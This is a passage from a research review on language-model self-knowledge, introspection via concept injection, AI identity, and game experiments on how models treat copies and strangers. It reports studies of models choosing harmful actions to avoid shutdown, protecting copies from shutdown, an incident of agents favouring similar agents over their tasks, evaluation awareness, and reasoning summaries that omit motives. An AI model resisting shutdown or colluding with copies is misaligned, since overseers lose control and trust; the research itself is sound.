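Self-descriptions could help detect emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave harmfully in unrelated situations. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) found that such models described themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after further training had corrected their behaviour. The effect was strong in models trained on bad answers to trivia questions and weaker in those trained on bad code. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) found that a model's self-description may not match its behaviour, depending on the subject of the training data. A model that describes itself as harmful is therefore worth investigating, but a model's description of itself as harmless is weak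 evidence that it is safe.

Self-descriptions can also pass harmful behaviour on to other models. In *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers took a version of GPT-4.1 that had become misaligned after training on unpopular aesthetic preferences, collected its statements about itself, and trained the original GPT-4.1 on them. The original became misaligned slightly more often than the model that produced the statements. The statements may still have been inaccurate, because a model's text can pass on its traits even without mentioning them. Agents that learn from one another's messages could spread misalignment this way.

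### Injecting a concept

In the experiments so far, researchers had to infer from a model's answers what it had access to. Concept injection lets them set part of the internal state themselves, so they know what a correct report would be. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* used this procedure:

1. Ask the model to tell you about a word, such as "bread", and record its internal activity. Subtract its average activity for other words, which leaves a pattern that represents bread.
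2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so in some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought, and add the pattern to its activity while it reads the question and answers.
4. Count the trial as a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, says that it detects something, and correctly names the concept, without having mentioned the word before reporting the detection.

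The last condition is needed because the bread pattern makes a model likely to write about bread anyway, and the model could then notice this in its own text. In one failed trial, the model reported detecting nothing, wrote the word "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence about its mental state, and only then reported an injected thought.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though some variants trained to avoid refusing requests gave many. Injection didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions whose answer was no. But when Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

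### What the models detect

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the most favourable layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 32%. Neither reported an injection when there was none. But they named the right concept at most 14% of the time, and their wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple".

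Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something is wrong without knowing what it is. In another experiment, they made the model appear to say the injected word at the start of the conversation. This helped the model name the concept much more than it helped the model detect the injection, which suggests that the two abilities work differently.

The models also made some absurd reports. With an injection at one of the better layers, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported thoughts injected into itself more often than it made either claim, so a general tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect.

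Singh and colleagues tested whether the models were detecting a change to their internal activity or just an odd situation. They added trials that left the activity unchanged but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had passed a version of Lindsey's test, often responded to these prompts by reporting that a concept had been injected into their activity. They still couldn't tell the prompts from real injections when the researchers offered "manipulated by text" as a separate answer. A mechanism that detects anything unusual, without identifying its source, would produce these results.

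In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) measured how much information an injection leaves for the model to find. They injected a disturbance into the model's activity on one of nine sentences and asked the model which one. With the best settings, the fully pretrained OLMo 3 32B was right 89.6% of the time, but a simple probe was right 99.1%. Even in a network with random weights, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. An injection leaves such an obvious trace that a model can report it without being able to inspect the rest of its processing.

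### A mechanism that training switches on

These criticisms limit what we can conclude from the reports, but the reports do have an internal cause, which *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traced in Gemma3-27B. Some features make the model answer "no" by default. An injection activates other features in earlier layers, which suppress the default and let the model answer "yes".

Before its later training, Gemma answered yes about 40% of the time whether or not there was an injection. In another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, the ability to tell the difference appeared when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. Nobody had rewarded it for detecting injections, so the ability is emergent in the sense used here. Rubin and colleagues' model could locate a disturbance without this later training, but it only had to choose a sentence, not decide whether a disturbance had occurred.

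Later training can also hide the ability, because it teaches models to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the internal pattern behind refusals, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Latent Introspection* without changing the network. Their 32-billion-weight Qwen model almost always denied that anyone had injected a concept earlier in the conversation. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, with almost no increase in false alarms.

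The model also became better at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's conclusion, but they reply that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to name that concept, whether or not the model has recognised it.

Models sometimes fail to report injected states that affect them, or mistake where those states came from. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) injected a pattern associated with pain, which changed the model's behaviour and could still be detected by a probe where the model formed its answer. The model almost never reported this pattern more often than control patterns, though after training it could name the state without error. In *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026), models that process images and text often reported an injected concept as something visible in the picture.

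Training can make models better at detecting injected concepts. According to *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a model trained to do this detected injections of concepts it hadn't trained on, with no false alarms. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) trained small models to say which of ten sentences contained an injection, which models with about a billion weights otherwise can't do. Such training could produce a useful instrument, but it may only teach models to detect injections. That skill might not extend to the motives and plans a co-player would want to know about, because those arise inside the model without being injected.

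### Recognising one's own text

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 could reliably tell its own text from text written by people. They also found that the better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more it favoured them when grading. This favouritism could be a problem when one instance of a model checks the work of another.

A model can separate its own text from human text just by knowing how AI systems write. Recognising itself among other models is much harder. In *Know Thyself?* (2025), ten models judged whether they had written a given text. Most scored below the 90% that a model would get by always saying no. When asked which of the ten had written the text, the models did little better than chance.

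*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) explains some of the earlier successes. Models tend to label any text they rate as good as their own, and one model's apparent ability to recognize its own writing declined when researchers made the texts equally long. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that models had little ability to recognize their own computer code, and it traced the recognition they did show to surface features of style.

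Models may have more information than they use. *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) reports that a simple classifier reading a model's internal activity can tell its summaries from human ones, though this again compares AI text only with human text. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an internal pattern in Llama-3-8B that researchers can adjust to make the model claim or deny having written a text. The model therefore has something like an internal marker for its own writing, but it may not apply it correctly.

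Newer models are much better at recognising authors in general. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and a model called Argon named the writer of about 60% of texts by the people they rated as most familiar, but at most 4% of texts by people they rated as unfamiliar. One model's ratings also predicted another model's accuracy, so the ratings partly reflect how well known each writer is, which makes them weaker evidence of self-knowledge. A model that can recognise authors might learn to recognise its own style from published examples, as it does a columnist's.

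Lindsey tested a way for a model to recognise its own words without relying on style. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a conversation as if Claude Opus 4.1 had said it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. If Lindsey also injected the pattern for that word into the model's earlier activity, the model accepted the word as intended. It was therefore checking the word against that activity. This method can't help a model recognise text from another conversation, because the model has no access to the activity that produced the text.

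### What counts as the same AI

The tests in this section differ in what counts as the model's self. When Lindsey's model denied that a word was its own, the self was a single running instance. Binder and colleagues asked Llama in one conversation what it would do in another, so it was predicting another instance with the same weights. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models were partly describing what they had been like before it.

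*The Artificial Self*, by Douglas and colleagues (2026), argues that human ideas about the self don't transfer neatly to AI. An online *Literature Review* of the paper lists five boundaries an AI could draw around itself. Three of them, the running instance, the weights and the model family or "lineage", are also on Hao and Ho's list. The other two are the collective, meaning all the instances running at once, and the persona, or the character the model shows in its behaviour. An AI that identifies with its lineage may see being replaced by a newer version as more like growing older than dying.

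Douglas and colleagues tested whether such descriptions affect behaviour. They gave an AI assistant a goal and a choice between taking a harmful action and being shut down before it could achieve the goal. *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors* reports that changing the description of the AI's identity in its instructions affected its choice about as much as changing the goal. This is evidence that a self-description can affect behaviour. But the researchers supplied the description, so the experiment doesn't show which identity the model would otherwise have had. Hao and Ho's experiment has the same limitation, because they trained models to identify with their weights or with a running process.

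The researchers also asked models to rate different identities. GPT-5.2 preferred to be described as a mechanism or a tool, and disliked descriptions that gave it power as part of a collective or a lineage. Claude models preferred to be agents with consistent intentions. The essay suggests that OpenAI may have trained GPT models to play down their own agency. If so, these ratings show what the models were trained to say about themselves, and are a poor guide to any self-model they use when they act. An online follow-up, *incoherent ai identities can also be stable*, added self-contradictory versions of the same identities and found that models can settle on those too, so the preferences don't depend entirely on whether an identity makes sense.

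### Whether self-prediction and prediction of others share machinery

Philosophers disagree about whether people know their own minds through a special inner sense or through the same kind of inference they use on everyone else. Singh and colleagues note that a language model could easily satisfy the second account. Blandfort and Pawar's results fit that account well, because each model's forecasts about itself matched other models' behaviour almost as well as its own, as if the forecasts came from a general idea of how AI assistants behave.

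Binder and colleagues propose that models simulate themselves, which suggests a different kind of sharing. A model that can work out its own response could use it to guess another model's, as simulation theory says people do with each other. It should then predict similar models well and unfamiliar ones badly. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* found a pattern like this. Models explained another model's internal features better the more similar the two models were. But Song and colleagues found a similar pattern without any sign of introspection, and models that learned from similar data would agree about many things even if neither simulated the other.

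Lederman and Mahowald sometimes injected a concept into Qwen's network, then asked Qwen either whether it had received an injection or whether another model had. At many layers, Qwen said yes as often about the other model as about itself, so the injection was affecting both answers equally. At other layers, it said yes much more often about itself, so some of the processing depends on which model the question is about.

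Other studies have found shared machinery but did not test self-prediction. Sahin and colleagues found that largely the same parts of a model registered outdated beliefs, outdated photographs and outdated computer data. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports evidence that language models use some of the same machinery for theory of mind and for inferring what a speaker means beyond the literal words. Models that reuse their parts in these ways might well use the same parts to represent themselves and others, but neither study shows that they do.

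Researchers could test this by adapting the swap that Prakash and colleagues used on beliefs. They would find the internal activity that carries a model's prediction of its own next move in a game, replace it with activity from a different prediction, and then ask the model what it and an unrelated co-player will do. If both answers changed, the two predictions would share that part of the network, and if only the answer about itself changed, they would be separate there. Asking about an identical copy would also show whether the model predicts a copy as it predicts itself or as it predicts a stranger.

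## Games that test how models treat copies and strangers

A model that predicts itself poorly may still treat a copy differently from a stranger. Researchers test this by keeping a game's payoffs fixed, changing what they tell the model about its co-player, and checking whether its choice changes. The model doesn't have to report anything about itself, and the description doesn't have to be true. The results mean little unless researchers also know how models play when they are told nothing about the co-player.

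### Ten rounds with the same partner

In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had five language models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In their prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gave each player 8 points and mutual defection gave each 5, while a lone defector got 10 and its partner got none. One program defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. GPT-4 scored 90 points this way, compared with 72 if it had forgiven the program, but the pair's combined score was 100 instead of 154.

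GPT-4 probably didn't calculate this. It played the same way in the last round as in earlier ones, and it didn't adjust when the researchers varied the chance that the game would continue. A player that was planning ahead would have taken both into account. GPT-4's play did change with what the researchers told it about the co-player. When they said the program would defect once and then cooperate, GPT-4 defected in all ten rounds. When they said that other players sometimes make mistakes, GPT-4 began to cooperate again after a defection.

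In the coordination game described earlier, GPT-4 took turns with its partner only when it had to predict the partner's move before choosing its own. Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play that game and the prisoner's dilemma against GPT-4, with or without this prediction step. When GPT-4 predicted first, it and the people coordinated more often, and people scored higher in the coordination game. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation rose slightly, but people's scores didn't change. People were also more likely to think they were playing another person when GPT-4 predicted first.

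Other models play differently. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, tested language models against 240 well-known strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models retaliated when provoked but were also generous, and they adapted within a few rounds when an opponent changed its strategy. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) compared 25 models across 38 games. The models scored similarly in coordination games, but in the prisoner's dilemma Anthropic's models cooperated 69–72% of the time and Google's 8–57%. Results from one or two models are therefore a poor guide to how other models will play.

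People cooperate more with a regular partner than with a series of strangers. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the human cooperation rate fell from 56.1% with a fixed partner to 28.5% when partners changed. No language model's rate fell by more than five percentage points. Qwen cooperated in every round with both kinds of partner, and Phi's rate rose from 28% to 50% when its partners changed.

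The Cooperative AI Foundation reports that recent models consistently defect in single-round dilemmas, whether or not they reason before answering. Li and Shirado, however, found in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* that models that reason first cooperate less than those that don't. Because recent models mostly defect in a single round, any cooperation produced by a description of the co-player is easy to see, which makes these games useful for testing such descriptions.

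### Told that the other player is you

*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) used a 20-round, two-player public goods game. Each player received 10 points per round, and the experimenters multiplied the common pot by 1.6, so each point contributed returned 0.8 points to each player. In half the games, they told each model that it was playing "another AI agent". In the other half, they told it that it was playing itself, so GPT-4o was told that its opponent was GPT-4o. In fact, GPT-4o always played Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick always played Qwen3.

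The researchers also told each model to prioritise collective welfare or its own payoff, or gave it neither instruction. The table shows how many more points per round each model contributed when it read its own name, in games where both players had the same instruction.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4 | Llama 4 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collective welfare | −2.3 | −0.4 | −1.1 | −2.8 |
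| Neither | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 | +0.1 |
| Own payoff | +3.0 | +3.3 | +2.0 | +2.6 |

Selfish models became more generous toward a supposed copy, while public-spirited models became less generous. The selfish models' change makes sense if a model expects its copy to match its contribution, since two players who give everything end each round with 16 points instead of 10. The public-spirited models' change is harder to explain. Long and Teplica suggest that these models may have worried that the other player would defect, but the models rarely wrote anything about playing against themselves.

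The effect also depended heavily on the wording. In a second study, the researchers rephrased the instructions, stopped asking for reasoning, and no longer repeated the rules and the opponent's name every round. With matching instructions, the differences shrank to between −0.6 and +0.5 points. The reminders may have caused some of the original effect. In one game, Sonnet 4 wrote of "the SEVENTH reminder" and interpreted the repetition as a growing emphasis on competition.

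A third study used real copies, with four instances of the same model in each game. Public-spirited Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 contributed more when they read their own names, by up to 2.5 and 1.5 points. This reverses the first result, but the groups were also larger, and each copy was responding to others that had read the same thing. No model in the three studies read that it was playing a different named model. GPT-4o might have changed its contributions just as much if it had read the name "Claude Sonnet 4", so the effect may come from naming any capable opponent, rather than the model itself.

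### A number for similarity

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Akash Kundu, Emanuel Tewolde and colleagues told nine models how similar a co-player's decision-making was to their own, from 0% to 100%, and that both players were trying to maximise their own points. The models then played a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the other player got 0.

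When the prompt didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six of the nine models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and they reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%. Some models treated the similarity score as the chance that the co-player would make the same choice as they did. The best choice then depends on what the co-player does the rest of the time. The most common assumption was that it defects, which makes cooperating the better choice above 50% similarity. If it does the opposite of whatever the model does, cooperating is better only above 75%.

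The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own scores and rarely about the total for both players, so their cooperation looks more self-interested than motivated by concern for the other player. Three of the nine models didn't follow the pattern. GPT-4o mixed cooperation and defection at every level of similarity. GPT 5.4 mini defected even at 100% similarity, because it treated the co-player as a separate decision-maker, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity, in 70% of its answers, but never at 100%.

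However, many models relied on the score regardless of what it measured. In some trials, Kundu and colleagues told them that it came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score was meaningless, and even they sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Three models cooperated when told that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. People make a similar mistake when they are more helpful to strangers who share their birthday. An agent could exploit this tendency just by claiming to be similar.

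Models also usually rated each other as highly similar after reading one another's answers and explanations, even on a difficult exam where their answers often differed. According to Kundu and colleagues, a 2026 study by Za, Panos and Cuheln found that cooperation depended on whether a model expected its co-player to reason the same way, not on whether the two were the same model.

### Guessing what others will guess

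In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) had 28 models play a guessing game. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two thirds of the average wins. If the others choose at random, their average is about 50 and the best guess is 33. If the others all work this out and guess 33, the best guess is 22, and repeating the argument eventually leads to 0. People typically guess between 22 and 33.

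The models were told that their opponents were humans, other AI models or "AI models like you". Twenty-one of them guessed clearly lower against AI models than against humans, with a median guess of 0 against both kinds of AI and 20 against humans. Kim calls these 21 models self-aware and concludes that they consider themselves more rational than other AIs, and other AIs more rational than humans.

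But a model could pass this test without any self-knowledge, using only the common belief that computers calculate better than people. Guessing 20 against humans isn't a sign of disdain either, since 20 wins if people guess 30 on average.

The evidence about how models see themselves comes from the difference between "other AI models" and "AI models like you", which averaged only 1.15 points. Twelve of the models had a median of 0 against other AIs, so they had little room to go lower. Among those with room, Claude Opus 4 fell from 8.25 to 3.25, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell only from 9 to 8. The models may also have taken "like you" to mean "as advanced as you". Kim acknowledges that scores could not fall below 0 and that the results are sensitive to this phrase.

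If all the players are exact copies and make the same guess, they tie whatever number they choose. A model that predicted its copies' guesses from its own would therefore have no reason to choose 0. Guessing 0 shows that the model expects its opponents to be rational, not that it expects them to do what it does.

### Credits and upkeep

A model might be generous to a copy because it cares what happens to the copy, because it expects something in return, or because the two want the same things. Andrew Perrault and Bryan Wilder designed the experiments in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* to tell such motives apart, partly in response to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents helped similar agents to the detriment of their own tasks.

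The model reads that it is one of many instances on a platform. In each round it chooses between two packages of work, which set the tasks and pay for itself and for another model. Every instance pays 10 credits per round for its computing. The platform permanently shuts down any instance whose balance falls below zero. Credits are worth about a dollar each, and an instance can later spend them on whatever it likes. Perrault and Wilder gave the models four kinds of choice:

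- **Credits.** One package pays the other model 40 credits and the chooser nothing. The alternative pays only the chooser, and the amount varies. A chooser that switches to the alternative when it offers 40 credits values both models' credits equally. One that switches at 10 values the other's credits a quarter as much as its own.
- **Its own shutdown.** The chooser has 9 credits. It can earn 1 more, just enough to pay for its computing, or let itself be shut down so that the other model gets 10,000.
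- **The other's shutdown.** The other model has 9 credits. The chooser can let it earn the 1 credit it needs, or take 100 credits for itself and let the other be shut down.
- **Tasks.** Both packages pay the same, but the chooser can give up some of the work it prefers so that the other model gets more of it.

The researchers first checked which work each model preferred. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol chose routine data annotation over tutoring, and summaries of its reasoning described annotation as easier or more reliable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 preferred a mixture of the two.

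The prompts described the other model in one of seven ways. It could be the chooser's own continuation, a fork of the chooser, or an instance with the same weights but a different history. In the other four descriptions it had different weights, and the prompt either included no further detail or included one more, which was that the model had similar goals, had similar capabilities, or had spent most of its spare resources on video games.

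### Separating concern from self-interest

In the baseline setting, the other model would never learn about the choice. In the public setting, every model the chooser met later could see it. Making a choice public gives the chooser a reason to build a good reputation but shouldn't change how much it cares about the other model. If the chooser is more generous in the public setting, some of its generosity there is therefore self-interested.

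Giving up preferred tasks is also better evidence of concern for the other model than giving up credits. A model might give away credits because it expects the other to spend them on goals they share, but it gains little from another model having pleasant work. One weakness is that the prompt didn't say which tasks the other model preferred, so a model could assume that its copy shared its preferences but had to guess a stranger's.

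Perrault and Wilder also compared descriptions that should make no practical difference. A continuation and a fork had the same weights and context, so helping either should bring the chooser the same benefits. If the chooser treats them differently, those benefits can't explain the difference. Equal treatment wouldn't show whether the benefits motivate the chooser, because it may care about both equally.

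The third setting, repeated evaluation, tested whether models would cooperate with copies because copies are predictable. The prompt described the game as a simulated evaluation used in training, with each model's reward equal to its average credits over many runs. Suppose a model can give a copy 40 credits or keep 10 for itself, and that it is the recipient as often as it is the chooser. If all copies give, they average 20 credits each per choice, but if they all keep, they average 5. A model that expects its copies to choose as it does should therefore give.

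### What the three models did

In the baseline setting, GPT-5.6 Sol valued another model's credits as much as its own if that model was its continuation, its fork or a model with similar goals. It valued other models' credits less than its own. When its choices were public, it gave other models more credits and more of the work it preferred, so reputation explained part of its generosity. Publicity didn't make it more willing to be shut down or more protective of others.

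In the repeated evaluation, Sol became much more selfish. It still gave some weight to credits for its continuation or for a model with similar goals, and it gave up preferred tasks for its continuation. Perrault and Wilder conclude that being able to predict its copies doesn't lead Sol to cooperate with them. That fits GPT 5.4 mini's refusal to cooperate even with a co-player described as 100% similar. But the prompt had just told Sol that its reward was its own credits, and Sol may have taken this as an instruction to collect as many as possible.

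GLM 5.3, a Chinese model, behaved much like Sol. It was somewhat willing to keep every kind of counterpart running, at about the same rate whether or not its choices were public, which suggests concern for them. It gave less similar models more credits and preferred tasks when its choices were public, which suggests self-interest as well. Like Sol, it became less cooperative in the repeated evaluation.

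Claude Fable 5.1 was generous to almost everyone. It valued other models' credits as much as its own, accepted its own shutdown for their benefit, refused to let them be shut down and nearly always gave up the work it preferred. The main exception was the model that played video games, which Fable was more willing to let be shut down. Making its choices public changed little, so Perrault and Wilder attribute most of Fable's generosity to concern for others. The evidence for this is weaker for shutdowns and tasks than for credits, because Fable was already so generous with shutdowns and tasks that a wish for a good reputation could hardly have made it more so. When its choices were public and it could give up its existence for its continuation, Fable refused to answer 43 times out of 48.

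Fable was also the only model whose choices in the repeated evaluation suggested that it expected copies to act as it did. It began to value credits for its continuation or fork above credits for other models, and it became more willing to let copies of itself be shut down for credits. Both changes are consistent with maximizing the copies' total credits, because 100 credits for one copy add more to that total than 1 credit for another.

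### A continuation and a fork

The descriptions of a continuation and a fork differed only in how they named the other model. Both called it "an instance with the same weights and same context window as you". Sol valued credits for either as much as its own. Yet it often accepted its own shutdown to give its continuation 10,000 credits, and almost never did so for a fork or any other model.

Sol was also very willing to let its continuation be shut down in exchange for 100 credits, so it wasn't simply protecting it. The only other counterpart it gave up so readily was a model with different weights and similar capabilities. With its continuation, Sol acted as if the two shared one account and it didn't matter which survived. Perrault and Wilder interpret this as Sol caring more about another model the closer that model seems.

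The word "continuation" may instead have led Sol to see the other model as itself, a little later. In that case Sol wasn't sacrificing anything and was acting in its own interest, with a broader idea of the self. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Perrault and Wilder acknowledge that an AI agent may not draw a firm line between itself and others. The instructions may also have encouraged the second explanation. In every condition they mentioned packages "for you and your own continuation" but never forks, so only the continuation had an established place in the scenario.

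The baseline prompt was also contradictory. In it, a continuation or fork had the same context as the chooser, including the present choice, but wouldn't receive the question or the answer. Both descriptions had this contradiction, so it doesn't explain why Sol treated them differently. The shared weights and context were also the same in both cases, so Sol's choice can't have depended only on those.

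### What the models wrote about their choices

Perrault and Wilder checked whether the models' written reasoning would have revealed these motives. They looked at the models' greater generosity when choices were public and their worse treatment of the model that played video games. They used Sol to classify whether each response mentioned reputation in the first case or disapproval in the second, and agreed with it on 90% of the 50 responses they checked by hand.

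The researchers could read GLM's full reasoning, and most of its changes in behaviour came from responses that gave the expected reason. But GLM also treated the video-game player differently when allocating tasks, and the reason wasn't clear from what it wrote. For Sol and Fable, the researchers could see only a summary of the reasoning and the short explanation that came with the answer. Fable's summaries and explanations usually reflected its changes in behaviour, while Sol's barely reflected several of its changes. Sol's full reasoning may have mentioned reputation even where the summary didn't, so these results don't show that Sol was unaware of its motives or hiding them.

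The researchers also counted how often each model mentioned, across 400 responses, that the situation might be a test or a simulation. GLM did so in 19% of baseline responses, 27% when choices were public and 46% in the repeated evaluation. Fable's rates were 4%, 5% and 29%. Sol mentioned it in only 4 of its 400 responses. The repeated-evaluation prompt identifies the task as an evaluation, so a model can have this information and not mention it. Awareness could be much higher than the measured rates in the other settings too.

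### How stable these dispositions are

Perrault and Wilder warn that current models don't have firm dispositions of this kind, and that a different framing or suggested role can change their behaviour dramatically. They present the study mainly as a method for testing future models. The other games support the warning. Rephrasing the instructions removed most of Long and Teplica's effect, and some of Kundu and colleagues' models cooperated much less when the prompt described the players' differences instead of their similarities. In the credits environment itself, one added paragraph made Sol and GLM far more selfish.

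These results therefore don't show that Fable is altruistic, or that Sol would give up its existence for a continuation outside this scenario. Comparisons within the same setting are more reliable than the rates themselves, because both sides share the same prompt. But the gap between continuation and fork comes from one model given one set of instructions.

Perrault and Wilder expect later models to be more consistent, because developers want agents that can work for long periods and deal with others whose interests differ from theirs. They also argue against dismissing behaviour as unreal just because a model was guessing what the experimenter wanted. Language models make such guesses all the time, including when their actions have real consequences. But a model may infer very different expectations from a marketplace or a company's software than from a page of rules about credits, so it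 could treat its copies differently in those settings.

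## Experiments with groups of language-model agents

An agent with one co-player can try to predict what that co-player will do. In a group of thirty, it would have to model 29 others who are all reacting to one another, and it usually sees little of what they do. Groups can still end up acting together. The agents may be predicting one another well, following a simple rule, or thinking alike, and an observer who sees only the outcome can't tell which.

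### A shared word that nobody chose

In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step, two randomly selected agents each picked one of ten letters. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points if they didn't. An agent saw only its own last five games, and its instructions didn't mention that it belonged to a group.

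With each of the four models, the whole group settled on a single letter, and groups of 200 did so too. Most early games failed, but when two agents happened to choose the same letter, both remembered it as a success. They were then more likely to choose it again, which produced more matches.

A simple mathematical model, in which agents only remember words and guess from memory, reproduces the way agreement grew. The language models may have done more, since they were prompted to predict a player's next move. But a convention can form without any agent considering what another believes.

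Groups also had preferences that their members lacked. When the only names available were the letters Q and M, agents showed no preference on their first move, yet the groups settled on one more often than the other. Testing agents individually would not have revealed this. Ashery and colleagues also found that a committed minority that always used a different name could get the rest to adopt it.

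### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, removed the memory and the rewards as well. Each agent started with one of two meaningless options, such as "k" or "z". At each step, one randomly selected agent saw a list of all the others' current choices and chose again. The prompt referred to the others as "friends" but contained no request for agreement.

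With 50 agents, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus became unanimous in every run, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For nearly all ten models, the probability that an agent chose the first option followed the same formula:

P = ½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)]

Here *m* is the share of agents supporting the first option minus the share supporting the second, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which the researchers call the majority force, measures how strongly a model follows the majority.

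Suppose 60% of the group supports the first option, so *m* is 0.2. If β is 1, an agent chooses that option about 60% of the time, so the split stays the same. If β is 3, it does so 77% of the time, and the majority grows. The group reaches unanimity in a reasonable time only if β exceeds roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, a threshold of about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

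In most models, β fell as the group grew, so each of these models had a group size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached a limit at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) attributes this limit to perception. Agents always adopted the majority option when the split was 75% to 25%, regardless of the list's length, but they had more trouble detecting a narrow majority in a long list. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation, but found that models counted about equally well in lists of different lengths. They therefore attribute the decline to the social setting. Under either explanation, the agents needed only to see which option was more popular.

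*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the study shows "a basic ingredient is in place" but does not show that agents can work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warns that conformity alone can make a group of individually well-aligned agents collectively misaligned.

### A game that punishes copying

Following the majority works when everyone should do the same thing, but *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) used a game in which agents usually have to act differently from one another. Ten agents each guess a whole number from 0 to 50, and their guesses must add up to a hidden number. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They can't communicate, see one another's guesses or find out how many players there are.

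Suppose the hidden number is 137, and all ten agents keep halving the range of possible guesses, as the instructions recommend. They all guess 25, then 12, 18, 15, 13 and 14. The last two guesses give totals of 130 and 140, so no shared guess can give 137. The group could succeed if seven agents guessed 14 and three guessed 13, but all ten have received the same feedback and have no obvious reason to differ.

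Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents received only the rules and the advice on searching. In the second, each agent also had a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. In the third, agents had personas and were also told to think about what others might guess, consider what roles they might be playing, and adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

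*An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence* (Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra, 2025) gives a reason to expect that the instruction would help. It cites evidence that human groups perform better when their members are good at theory of mind, and suggests that AI systems with this ability would improve groups in similar ways.

### Telling coordination from moving together

If every agent raises its guess after hearing "too low", the guesses move together even though no agent is adjusting to the others. Riedl used information theory to distinguish this shared response from coordination. The basic measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another.

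Synergy is information that two sources provide only in combination. For example, if a stairwell light is on when its two switches are in different positions, you need to know both positions to work out whether it is on. Redundancy is information that either source provides by itself. Agents that all react identically are redundant, because any one of them predicts the others.

Riedl measured how much information two agents' current guesses gave about their next guesses, and how much of that information was synergy. Riedl also measured how much information three agents' guesses gave about the group's next error, then compared the results with those from shuffled versions of the same games. Swapping guesses between agents within a round removes any stable roles, and shuffling the order of rounds removes the way agents respond to one another over time. If the real games contain more information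 than the shuffled ones, the excess comes from what the shuffling removed.

In the plain and persona conditions, three agents' guesses gave almost no more information about the group's next error than they did in the shuffled games. With the instruction to think about others, they gave significantly more. Agents also differed from one another more consistently when they had personas, and more still when they also had the instruction.

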